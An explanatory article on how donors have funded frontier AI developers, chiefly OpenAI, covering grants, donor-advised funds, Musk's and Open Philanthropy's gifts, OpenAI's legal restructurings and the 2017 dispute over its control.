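# Philanthropic funding of frontier AI developers and the criticism of grants to AI labs

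## In what forms can a donor pay for frontier AI research?

Charitable donors have helped fund some of the organisations that build the most advanced AI systems. Unlike an investor, a donor gets no share of the organisation, and has only the influence that the two sides agreed on beforehand. The best-documented recipient is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which began as a nonprofit in 2015. Elon Musk, one of its founders, gave it about $38 million. In 2017 it received another $30 million from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Critics have objected to vague goals and harmful side effects in this kind of giving, and Musk sued OpenAI over what happened to his money.

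Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), its public explanation of the grant, states that the money "is not an investment" and that Open Philanthropy held no equity in OpenAI. In return for the grant, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, got a seat on OpenAI's board. Microsoft, by contrast, agreed in July 2019 to invest $1 billion in OpenAI's new commercial arm in return for a partnership interest and rights to as much as $20 billion of profits, according to a federal judge's January 2026 order in Musk's case (FindLaw's *Elon MUSK, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel ALTMAN, et al., Defendants*). Unlike a donor, an investor also has a stake it can sell. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and Fortune (2025) reported that the stake later sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying FTX's customers.

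A frontier AI developer, or lab for short, is a nonprofit or company that trains AI systems at or near the most capable level of its time. Which organisations qualify changes over time. In 2017 Open Philanthropy was looking for organisations outside universities and government that were explicitly trying to build "transformative AI", were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best, with the company Vicarious as a possible third.

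### Gifts of money

A grant is money given for a charitable purpose, with no ownership or repayment in return. Funders call a grant general support, or unrestricted money, if the recipient may spend it on anything within its mission. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant of this kind, worth $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI could spend it on salaries, on computers or on making its systems more capable, which Open Philanthropy described as most of what OpenAI did at the time.

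A donor of general support gets whatever terms it has negotiated, including any reports. Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a deeper one before any renewal. Outsiders have less information. A US charity files a public annual return, Form 990, which describes its three largest programmes and what it spent on them. OpenAI's 2024 return for its nonprofit lists $7.67 million of expenses under one such programme, nearly all of it grants to other organisations, with a short description that mentions a basic income study and research on economic impact. No reader could trace one donor's money through the return. The Internal Revenue Service and the state attorney general can demand more information.

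With a restricted gift, the recipient agrees to use the money only for a stated purpose and must be able to show that it did. The attorney general can enforce this agreement, and in some circumstances so can the donor. In the standard example, given in the order on FindLaw, a hospital can use a gift for its general purposes on any of its work, but must use a gift "to support medical research" for that research.

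Restricted gifts are harder to distinguish from general support when the recipient is a lab. About $12.7 million of Musk's money went to a specific use, the rent on OpenAI's offices between 2016 and 2020. But the conditions Musk says he attached to his giving were that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and that its work be open source. OpenAI answered that he had given for its general purposes. Much of the later litigation was about which description was right, and a short letter signed by both sides in 2016 might have settled the question.

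### Computing

Training a frontier system takes a lot of computing power, so a technology company can support a lab with computing instead of money. OpenAI (2015), the post that introduced the organisation, lists Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, among the founding donors. Microsoft supplied computing at a discount in 2016, and OpenAI named it as a sponsor in exchange.

The supplier gets publicity and a working relationship with the lab from such an arrangement. Three years later, Microsoft became the exclusive cloud provider to both the nonprofit and its commercial arm. The discount may have had little to do with that, but the later deal shows why a supplier's support in kind is hard to classify as simple generosity. This form of support is also the hardest for outsiders to check. A discount appears in the lab's accounts mostly as a smaller bill, and how much the supplier gave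 up depends on a price the lab never paid. Any right to inspect how the lab uses the machines has to come from the contract.

Cash donations also paid for computing. When OpenAI (2018) announced a group of new individual donors, it said it was broadening its funding to spend more on staff and "compute resources".

### Shares and charitable investments

A philanthropist who cares about how AI develops can buy shares in a lab. If they use personal money, they are an investor like any other. The lab owes them whatever information the investment contract provides for, and charity regulators have no role.

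A charitable foundation can also buy a stake in a developer and give away any gains. When OpenAI (2019) announced its commercial arm, it named Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures among the investors. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the OpenAI nonprofit. These investors all signed an agreement that the company's duty to its charter came before their financial interests.

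The public can see a little more of a foundation's stake than of a private investor's, because a private foundation lists its holdings in its annual tax return, Form 990-PF. The 2019 return of Hoffman's Aphorism Foundation, according to a copy on Siviq, a website that republishes tax filings, lists "Summersafe (FKA OpenAI)" among many hedge funds and venture funds, at a market value of about $14.6 million. The entry shows that the foundation owned part of OpenAI and what it thought that part was worth, but not how OpenAI used the money.

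Foundations can also make program-related investments, which are loans or share purchases made for a charitable reason, often on terms that a commercial investor would refuse. The IRS requires that the main purpose be to advance the foundation's charitable aims, and that neither income nor a rise in value be a significant purpose. It also excludes lobbying and election campaigns. One test of the motive is whether people who invest only for profit would have accepted the same terms. The law firm Adler & Colvin found that the IRS had approved charitable loans at interest rates from 0 to 15%, usually below the market rate. The foundation can reuse the money when it is returned, and, according to The Conversation, the investment may count towards the 5% that foundations must pay out each year.

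In return, the foundation has to supervise the recipient more closely. Where the supervision rules apply, it must obtain a written commitment that the recipient will use the funds only for the purpose of the investment, according to the IRS's *Examples of Program-Related Investments* (2012). The foundation also has to monitor how the recipient changes, since a critical change in circumstances can end the investment's charitable status.

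A young frontier lab that commercial investors would not fund might well qualify for a program-related investment. Typical examples of these investments are low-interest loans to needy students and high-risk investments in low-income housing, but the rules also allow a foundation to buy shares in a for-profit company, even one with a high potential return. The case for qualifying is much weaker when a venture capital firm is investing in the same company at the same time, as Khosla Ventures did with OpenAI in 2019.

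### How a dollar reaches a lab through other charities

Large donors often pay through an intermediary, and Musk used two kinds. One was a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives gifts on behalf of a project without charitable status of its own. Until OpenAI was recognized as a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, Musk paid its fiscal sponsor, YC.org, which had assured him beforehand that it would be able to pass the money on.

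After OpenAI had its own tax-exempt status, Musk gave through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity, which owns the money and usually follows the donor's advice on where to give it. According to the judge's order on FindLaw, Musk could take a tax deduction in the year he contributed, but he could not take the money back. The sponsoring charities had no legal duty to follow his advice to give it to OpenAI, but they did, and OpenAI received the money as grants from other charities. Neither side in the case could identify a time when an intermediary had failed to forward Musk's money as he directed.

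Giving through a donor-advised fund is more private than a foundation's grant, because the sponsoring charity does not have to tell the public whose account a grant came from. The donor can also delay the grant, since no law sets a date by which money must leave a particular account. The IRS can refuse deductions and tax the people involved where promoters have set up accounts to benefit donors and their families, but these checks don't cover what a lab does with a grant. OpenAI argued in court that a donor who had given his money to another charity first had lost any legal interest in it, but the judge rejected this argument in January 2026.

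### Grants to charities and grants to companies

US law treats a private foundation's grant differently according to who receives it. A private foundation is a charity typically funded by one person, family or company. One example is Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, which published its own notice of the $30 million grant that Open Philanthropy had recommended. A foundation can give to a public charity, broadly one with wider support, without further formalities. If it makes a grant to a company, the IRS taxes the grant unless the foundation exercises "expenditure responsibility", and the same applies to loans and program-related investments. The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* lists the steps. The foundation first looks into the recipient's history and management. It then gets a signed commitment to repay any money not used for the purpose, report every year on spending and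 progress, and open the books on request. Finally, it reports the grant to the IRS on its own return. Missing any of these requirements triggers the tax. The Mannheimer Charitable Trust lost in the US Tax Court because its paperwork lacked the necessary commitments.

Under these rules, a foundation that gives $30,000 to a company must collect annual reports, while one that gives $30 million to a lab organised as a public charity need not, even if the two recipients are doing identical research. The rules do not apply to an ordinary purchase of shares, because it is not a grant.

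### OpenAI's legal forms, 2015 to 2026

A lab's legal form also determines whether it can sell shares, and OpenAI has changed its form twice. It started on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company that could have no owners and depended on gifts.

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a commercial arm that it called a "capped-profit" company. The nonprofit's board kept control, investors and employees could earn a limited return, and the nonprofit would own whatever was left over. Returns were capped at 100 times the investment for the first investors, 20 times for Microsoft's $1 billion in 2019, and six times for its further $2 billion in 2021. According to the order on FindLaw, investors and employees stood to receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit shared in the remainder. OpenAI also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual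 property into the new entity, so work that donors had paid for ended up in a business that outsiders could invest in.

OpenAI's present form dates from 28 October 2025, when board chair Taylor announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the company had finished reorganising. The original nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The commercial arm became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints all OpenAI Group's directors and held 26% of its shares at the outset. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The reorganisation removed the caps on returns, and every owner now has ordinary shares.

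OpenAI's nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. By the end of the year it had shares and rights to further shares worth about $167 billion, according to the tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. In June 2026 OpenAI took a first step towards selling shares to the public, the Associated Press reported (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). A public listing would let investors and employees sell their holdings on a stock exchange. Musk's gifts and Open Philanthropy's grant did not come with shares.

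## Who has given money to frontier AI developers, and how much?

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said its backers had together committed $1 billion and it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. The backers it named were Musk, Sam Altman (now OpenAI's chief executive), Greg Brockman (now its president), LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman, the investor Peter Thiel, Jessica Livingston of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, Amazon, the IT company Infosys, and YC Research, a nonprofit that grew out of Y Combinator. The announcement did not include individual amounts.

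Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, according to OpenAI (2024), which published some of the founders' emails that March after Musk sued. Musk wrote that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless", suggested announcing $1 billion, and promised to cover whatever the others did not provide. Readers of the announcement could not have known that the total depended on his offer to cover an unknown shortfall.

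While it still depended on gifts, OpenAI received about 13% of the $1 billion it had been pledged. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page of figures from the nonprofit's tax returns, lists contributions of $130.5 million from 2016 to 2019 and $7.7 million over the next five years. OpenAI (2024) gave a similar figure, $137 million in cash donations, in a December 2024 post about its structure.

At the trial in April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked Musk several times whether he had given anywhere near $1 billion. Musk answered that he had started to lose trust in the team around 2017 and had also contributed his reputation and ideas, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

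### Musk's $38 million

The best figure for Musk's giving to OpenAI is approximately $38 million, which the judge listed among the undisputed facts in her January 2026 order in his case, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The judge broke this down into $5 million a quarter "from 2016 to 2017" and $12.7 million for the rent on OpenAI's offices from September 2016 to September 2020.

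The quarterly gifts can't have continued through both years, because eight payments of $5 million would alone total $40 million. Subtracting the rent leaves about $25 million, enough for five payments. This fits the testimony of Musk's money manager, Jared Birchall, that the quarterly payments lasted about a year, according to Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight*. Musk kept paying the rent for two and a half years after he left the board in February 2018, and these later payments totaled just under $10 million.

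Other accounts put the total at $44 million. In the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), Musk's lawyers claimed that he had given more than $44 million in cash, with over $15 million in 2016, nearly $20 million in 2017 and further payments until September 2020. Both versions include roughly $9 million to $10 million after 2017, so the extra $6 million must be in the first two years, for which the complaint lists about $35 million and the court's figures leave about $28 million.

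The reason for this gap is unclear, but $38 million is the safer number. A complaint contains one side's allegations, and Musk's side later stopped using the higher figure. His lawyers wrote $38 million in a January 2026 filing, and Musk told the jury, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million." OpenAI's statement that it had raised "less than $45M" from him is consistent with either total.

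Musk had previously claimed much more. In March 2023 he wrote on Twitter that he had donated about $100 million, and two months later he told CNBC it was around $50 million. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* (2023) checked these claims against tax and charity filings and could trace only about $15 million to him. It estimated an upper limit of $57.4 million by subtracting the $75.8 million given by other known donors from the $133.2 million the nonprofit had received by 2021. The $38 million that later came out in court is below that limit but more than twice the amount traced to Musk in public filings.

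The two sides also disagree about Musk's share of OpenAI's early funding. OpenAI says it was less than a third. Musk claimed in a January 2026 filing that he gave 60% of "early seed funding", according to Claims Journal's *Musk Seeks up to $134 Billion From OpenAI And Microsoft* (2026). If his $38 million was 60%, the seed funding was about $63 million, which is less than half of what OpenAI had received by the end of 2019. Musk's side must be counting a shorter period or leaving out some donors. His share of all gifts up to the end of 2019 was about 29%.

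### The other donors to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy and a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation also gave OpenAI $30 million each. Open Philanthropy's grant came with a board seat. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation is a charity that manages many donor-advised funds, and the tax filings do not show whose fund the money came from, so the public may not know who one of OpenAI's largest donors is.

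The reported dates of these gifts don't quite match the contributions OpenAI reported. TechCrunch dated Open Philanthropy's three instalments of $10 million to 2017, 2018 and 2019, and apparently dated the community foundation's gift to 2019 too. But OpenAI reported only $33.6 million of contributions for 2019. Its 2018 return may explain this. According to the copy on Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, OpenAI received $20 million in 2018 that a donor had pledged in 2017. The return doesn't name the donor, but Open Philanthropy would still have owed $20 million after its first instalment.

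Hoffman gave about $11 million through his Aphorism Foundation. The first $1 million went through YC.org, and TechCrunch's total for the other donors implies that the foundation then gave $5 million in each of 2017 and 2018. OpenAI says that Hoffman paid for salaries and operations in late 2017, when Musk was withholding money during an argument about the organisation's future. Altman lent OpenAI $3.75 million to get started and then forgave the loan, a gift of $3.78 million including interest.

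Among the people and organisations named in the 2015 announcement, YC Research never donated, and TechCrunch found no record of a gift from Thiel. Infosys confirmed that it had donated but wouldn't say how much, and OpenAI declined to give figures for Brockman and Livingston. The donors OpenAI welcomed in February 2018 are also listed without amounts. They were the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, the video game executive Gabe Newell, Michael Seibel of Y Combinator, Skype's co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and the athletes Ashton Eaton and Brianne Theisen-Eaton.

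Together, these donors can have given at most about $19 million, a seventh of the total, which is what remains of the $133.2 million after subtracting Musk's $38 million and TechCrunch's $75.8 million. This assumes that OpenAI's tax returns counted all of Musk's rent payments as contributions.

The table lists the gifts for which there is a public amount.

| Donor | Recipient | Year | Amount | Form | Source |
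|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | OpenAI, at first through YC.org | 2016–17 | about $25 million | Quarterly cash gifts | *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* |
| Elon Musk | OpenAI | 2016–20 | $12.7 million | Office rent | *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* |
| Elon Musk | OpenAI | 2017–18 | $262,400 | Tesla cars for employees, and upgrades | TechCrunch |
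| Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | from 2017 | $30 million | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| Unnamed, through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation | OpenAI | about 2019 | $30 million | Donor-advised fund | TechCrunch |
| Reid Hoffman's foundation | OpenAI, partly through YC.org | 2016–18 | about $11 million | Cash gifts | TechCrunch |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 2016 | $3.8 million | Forgiven loan | TechCrunch |
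| Unnamed, through Donors Trust | OpenAI | 2018 | $100,000 | Donor-advised fund | TechCrunch |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | from 2016 | $50 million or more | Computing credits and discounts | OpenAI |
| Google | OpenAI | not stated | $50 million or more | Computing credits and discounts | OpenAI |
| Amazon | OpenAI | not stated | $1.8 million | Computing credits and discounts | OpenAI |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | not stated | $129,000 | A high-performance computer | TechCrunch |

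The computing figures are less certain than the rest. OpenAI reported credits and discounts worth over $100 million, not far below all the cash it raised, but TechCrunch found only about $800,000 of donated cloud services from Amazon and Microsoft. The figures probably differ because OpenAI later counted discounts from a list price as well as free services.

Microsoft's 2016 discount was also less of a gift than it looks. According to Musk's complaint, Microsoft first offered OpenAI cheap computing on condition that it promote Microsoft's products. Musk told Altman the proposal made him feel "nauseous". The complaint says Microsoft eventually dropped the marketing condition and charged a higher price that was still below the market rate. The judge's order, however, says OpenAI agreed to name Microsoft as a sponsor.

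### Why gifts stopped being enough

OpenAI's spending more than quadrupled between 2016 and 2018, and most of the increase went on computing. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars. The figures for gifts and total spending come from ProPublica, and those for cloud computing come from TechCrunch.

| Year | Gifts received | Total spending | Spending on cloud computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
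| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 | 7.9 |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 30.6 |

OpenAI spent a fifth of its budget on cloud computing in 2016 and almost 60% in 2018. In 2018 it received about $30 million, plus $20 million that a donor had pledged the year before, but it spent more than that total. It finished the year with net assets of $2.2 million, enough for about two weeks of spending. It had also promised Google at least $63 million for cloud computing over two years, and had used this up by the summer of 2019.

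In early 2017, OpenAI's founders started calculating how much computing they might need to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. They concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise.

They considered several ways to get the money. Brockman, Altman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, seemed to favour a for-profit affiliate, while Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company Tesla as its "cash cow". In September 2017 Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to keeping it a nonprofit. This was a serious threat because so much of OpenAI's money came from him. That November, Brockman and Sutskever showed Musk strategies for raising more donations. In January 2018, according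 to Musk's complaint, Altman suggested that OpenAI sell its own cryptocurrency, and Musk rejected the idea.

OpenAI found new donors in 2018, but they could not have closed a gap of this size. In December, Musk emailed his former colleagues that "even raising several hundred million won't be enough" and that OpenAI needed billions per year immediately. The following year, OpenAI estimated that building AGI would cost on the order of $10 billion, more than 70 times what donors had given it.

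Much of this account comes from OpenAI's posts about its dispute with Musk, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that it had no alternative. But the tax returns support the account on costs, and Musk described a similar scale in his own email. The need for capital may not have been the founders' only motive. In private notes from September 2017, which the judge quoted, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The evidence that gifts were running out is strong, but it does not show that the founders had to choose the structure they did.

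Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft and other backers were not willing to donate billions and wanted a return. OpenAI's new commercial arm raised a first round of just over $100 million in 2019, followed by $1 billion from Microsoft, about half of it in credits for Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's investment was more than seven times what OpenAI had received in gifts since it started.

Microsoft invested another $2 billion in March 2021, with the right to get back up to $12 billion. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, it agreed to invest $10 billion more, with the right to get back up to $60 billion, a limit that would rise from 2025. Together with its earlier investment, these came to $13 billion, about 100 times the gifts. Microsoft added $750 million in late 2024.

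Donations to OpenAI's nonprofit almost stopped once investors were funding the company. The nonprofit received $2.7 million in 2020 and $3,066 in 2021. Apart from about $5 million in 2023, it has received very little since. Fortune (2026) reported contributions of $4,433 for 2024. The nonprofit's expenses fell from over $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, as the staff and research moved to the commercial arm. By May 2026, when a jury found that Musk had sued too late, OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

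### Donors who bought shares

Some of OpenAI's donors later invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. Hoffman's foundation put $50 million into OpenAI's commercial arm, according to TechCrunch, more than four times what it had given the nonprofit. The foundation said the investment was charitable because the business would provide AI technology to the public, through open-source licences "where appropriate".

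Musk did not invest in OpenAI's new for-profit company. In August 2018, OpenAI had sent him a summary of the terms, which advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Birchall testified that he thought it unrealistic for a for-profit company to ask for donations. When OpenAI announced the company in March 2019, Musk asked Altman to make explicit that Musk had no financial interest in it.

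Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. That May, Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Moskovitz also invested. Both had already helped fund OpenAI, Tallinn as one of the new donors of 2018 and Moskovitz through Open Philanthropy. Anthropic did not say how much each invested.

FTX's $500 million stake in Anthropic, bought in 2022, was much larger. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was also a major donor to work on the risks of AI, but the stake belonged to his businesses. FTX collapsed later in 2022, so the proceeds of the shares went towards repaying customers, not to charity.

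### Labs that still depend on gifts

A few nonprofit AI developers still get much of their money from donors or public grants, but none of them trains frontier systems in 2026. Kyutai, a Paris laboratory best known for AI that holds spoken conversations, had the most funding of these developers at launch. It opened in November 2023 with almost €300 million from the French businessmen Xavier Niel and Rodolphe Saadé and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt.

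The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, publishes language models along with the data and code used to train them. Allen's fortune has paid for much of its work. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia announced $152 million of support for a project the institute leads, each providing about half.

EleutherAI started in 2020 as a group of volunteers who met online, and became a nonprofit in 2023 with backing from companies including Hugging Face and Stability AI. It is smaller than the other labs here. In 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, then one of the largest language models that anyone could download, but commercial developers have since built far more advanced models.

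The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to design AI that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero began with about $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences.

Kyutai's founding money, the largest of these sums, was about 3% of what Microsoft agreed to invest in OpenAI in January 2023. LawZero's $30 million was slightly less than OpenAI's cloud computing bill for 2018.

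## What did the donors want, and what terms did they get?

Open Philanthropy wanted a say in how OpenAI handled safety, and Musk wanted a rival to Google. OpenAI first asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy instead proposed $30 million of general support and a partnership. It expected the money to do some good on its own, but wrote that the case for the grant depended on the partnership.

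### Open Philanthropy's argument

Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving so much come down to five premises:

1. Transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, may arrive within 20 years.
2. If it does, a few organisations at the leading edge of AI research will have far more influence over what happens than groups that work only on reducing risk.
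3. OpenAI is likely to be one of those few.
4. A funder that works closely with OpenAI can influence its approach to safety.
5. That influence is worth more than funding any particular line of research.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. If each had a 70% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all five were true would be about 17%. Open Philanthropy was willing to make grants on odds like these, and wrote that it would invest a lot "for a relatively small chance of very large impact".

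Karnofsky had explained this policy, which he called hits-based giving, in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy. A hits-based funder makes many risky grants, expecting a few large successes to make up for the failures. Karnofsky was open to funding work that was more than 90% likely to fail, as long as its expected value was high enough. The expected value of a grant is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. He gave the example of two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. He considered them equally promising because 10% of 5,000 is 500.

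The example assumes that a failed grant does nothing. Suppose the riskier grant also had a 5% chance of causing 5,000 deaths. Its expected value would fall to 250 deaths prevented, half that of the safe grant. Karnofsky did tell grantmakers in his essay to consider how much damage a misguided project could do. Open Philanthropy's 2017 explanation of the OpenAI grant lists the hoped-for benefits but does not describe a worst case.

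Karnofsky also warned against expecting to justify every grant fully in writing, because staff might then avoid good projects that were hard to explain. Open Philanthropy took this approach with OpenAI, writing that it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate its full thinking about the size of the grant and giving a few notes instead. It didn't publish probabilities for its argument's premises, so outsiders could judge whether the argument made sense but not whether the probabilities were reasonable.

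The funder has since become stricter. *Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving's current statement of the policy, repeats the example of the two grants but adds that the funder does not fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. The funder also suspects its estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic. *Hits-Based Giving* lists early support for David Baker, who went on to win a Nobel Prize for protein design, among the successful bets and research on using gene technology against malaria among the disappointments, but it doesn't list OpenAI as either.

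### How the premises have held up

In 2017 there was good reason to doubt that transformative AI was close, because researchers did not know how to build it. Sutskever told Musk in February 2016 that "we lack key ideas", and in July 2017 he still thought several were missing, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' correspondence. Even so, he expected AI to prove a long-standing unproven theorem and to power convincing chatbots within three years. Both have happened, but later than he predicted. The 20 years end in 2037, and the premise looks much stronger now than in 2017.

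It was also unclear that a few labs would matter most. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had 83, and the next four institutions were all universities, with 20 to 30 each. Karpathy also pointed out that anyone could quickly copy a published advance. But Sutskever had already written in June 2017 that a lab needed a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to be competitive, a change that favoured large organisations.

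Sutskever was right about this. Companies with very large computing budgets now train the leading systems, which supports Open Philanthropy's second premise. But a funder trying to get close to the right labs in 2017 could not have shortlisted Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors, because it did not exist yet.

The main doubt about OpenAI itself was whether it had enough money. Karpathy estimated that DeepMind's operating expenses in 2016 were around $250 million before computing costs, more than 20 times what OpenAI spent that year. In December 2018 Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to DeepMind and Google at 0% "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". Microsoft's investment seven months later brought that change in resources. By May 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Open Philanthropy judged OpenAI's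 prospects very well, but its 2017 case for the grant described a nonprofit, and the organisation that became so important was a business funded by investors.

The fourth premise, that closeness would bring influence, depended on OpenAI's leaders being willing to listen. Open Philanthropy thought they largely shared its values. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, because keeping some breakthroughs secret might be safer, but it believed OpenAI had come to agree. The founders' emails suggest it was right about their views. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote privately that it would make sense to be less open as AI got closer, and Musk answered "Yup".

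Open Philanthropy seems to have had less success in influencing OpenAI's corporate form. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and was his link to OpenAI, sent him a summary of a conversation with Altman. According to her, Altman said that Karnofsky "was irked by the move to for-profit" and might offer a larger grant if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had made no firm commitment. This account is third-hand and does not cover what Karnofsky did later as a director. If it is accurate, the funder was unhappy with OpenAI's largest decision about its structure within six months of the grant and considered offering more money to prevent it. OpenAI announced its commercial arm 18 months after Zilis's message.

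The last premise, which compares influence with research, is the hardest to test. Open Philanthropy argued that nobody could plan well for events more than ten years away, so a close relationship with OpenAI could be useful in many situations, while a particular line of research would help only if the future turned out a certain way. It also expected to learn about the field, meet top researchers and make safety research a more respectable career.

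The obvious objection to the OpenAI grant is how much it cost. Open Philanthropy also gave about $2.6 million over three years to buy computing power for Jacob Steinhardt's AI safety lab at UC Berkeley, and the OpenAI grant could have paid for 11 grants of that size. Open Philanthropy did not publish an estimate of what either kind of grant would achieve, so readers had no basis for comparing their expected results in 2017 and have little basis now.

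### The terms of the grant

The published terms were short:

- OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years as general support.
- Open Philanthropy would have no equity.
- Karnofsky would join the board and, jointly with one other director, oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work.
- Karnofsky planned to visit roughly once a week for all-staff and other meetings.
- Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year, and a more in-depth review at the end of the three years to consider renewal.

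Karnofsky expected to use his board seat to argue for research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend and where he saw promising work to do. He also wanted to argue for more analysis of future policy problems and a focus on high-quality basic research. The published terms did not require OpenAI to spend any of the money on safety, and they gave Open Philanthropy no right to withhold an instalment if it was unhappy. The seat was its only formal power. The review questions were about whether OpenAI was a positive force, which left a lot to the funder's judgement.

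Open Philanthropy also explained why it usually avoids supplying most of a grantee's budget. An organisation with one dominant funder depends on that funder and answers mainly to it, and the public may hold the funder responsible for what the organisation does. The grantee may also follow poor advice from the funder because no other supporter is strong enough to balance it, but if the funder withholds its opinion, the grantee has almost no accountability.

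Open Philanthropy was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding. Its $10 million a year equaled about 35% of OpenAI's spending in 2017 and 19% in 2018. Keeping to that share also limited its power over OpenAI, which could survive losing a funder of that size. Musk was much closer to providing too large a share, which Open Philanthropy wanted to avoid. He was giving $5 million a quarter, an annual rate equal to about 70% of OpenAI's 2017 spending.

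### What Musk wanted

Altman first pitched Musk in May 2015, arguing that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to build it first. When Brockman asked Musk in February 2016 how much to offer recruits, Musk told him to offer more, and wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Two months later, Musk told an aide that he had helped create OpenAI so that no single company or person would control AI.

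Musk and Open Philanthropy were therefore paying for different things. Open Philanthropy saw OpenAI and DeepMind as the two best candidates for a partnership, and could have got some of what it wanted from either. Musk needed OpenAI to keep up with DeepMind, and keeping up became more expensive every year. *Here's how Gabe Newell and Hideo Kojima ended up* (Lawler, 2026) reproduces an email in which Musk told Newell, another OpenAI donor, that he had lost confidence in OpenAI as "an effective counterweight to Google/Deepmind". He had decided to attempt this through Tesla instead.

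In October 2015, Altman suggested that he and Musk become the first members of a Safety Board, which would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that they should discuss it before he funded anything, according to emails published by The Verge. But Musk and OpenAI never signed a gift agreement. Musk acknowledged this in court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). He told the jury, "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," and said he had relied on OpenAI's founding mission and corporate charter.

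OpenAI's lawyers asked every witness to describe a specific restriction on Musk's gifts, and none could, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). Those witnesses included Birchall, Zilis and Musk's former chief of staff, Sam Teller. If Musk had conditions in mind when he gave the money, he does not seem to have told the people who handled it for him.

### The emails of September 2017

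Musk stated a condition most clearly after he had given most of his money, at the end of a negotiation about turning OpenAI into a company. OpenAI (2024) published many of the messages. In early September 2017, Brockman reported that Musk seemed unwilling to accept less than 50% to 60% of the shares. On 13 September, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew. Two days later, on Musk's instructions, Birchall registered a public benefit corporation for the conversion.

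On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman emailed Musk and Altman. They wrote that they badly wanted to work with Musk, but that the plan could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement, because they didn't understand why he wanted to be chief executive.

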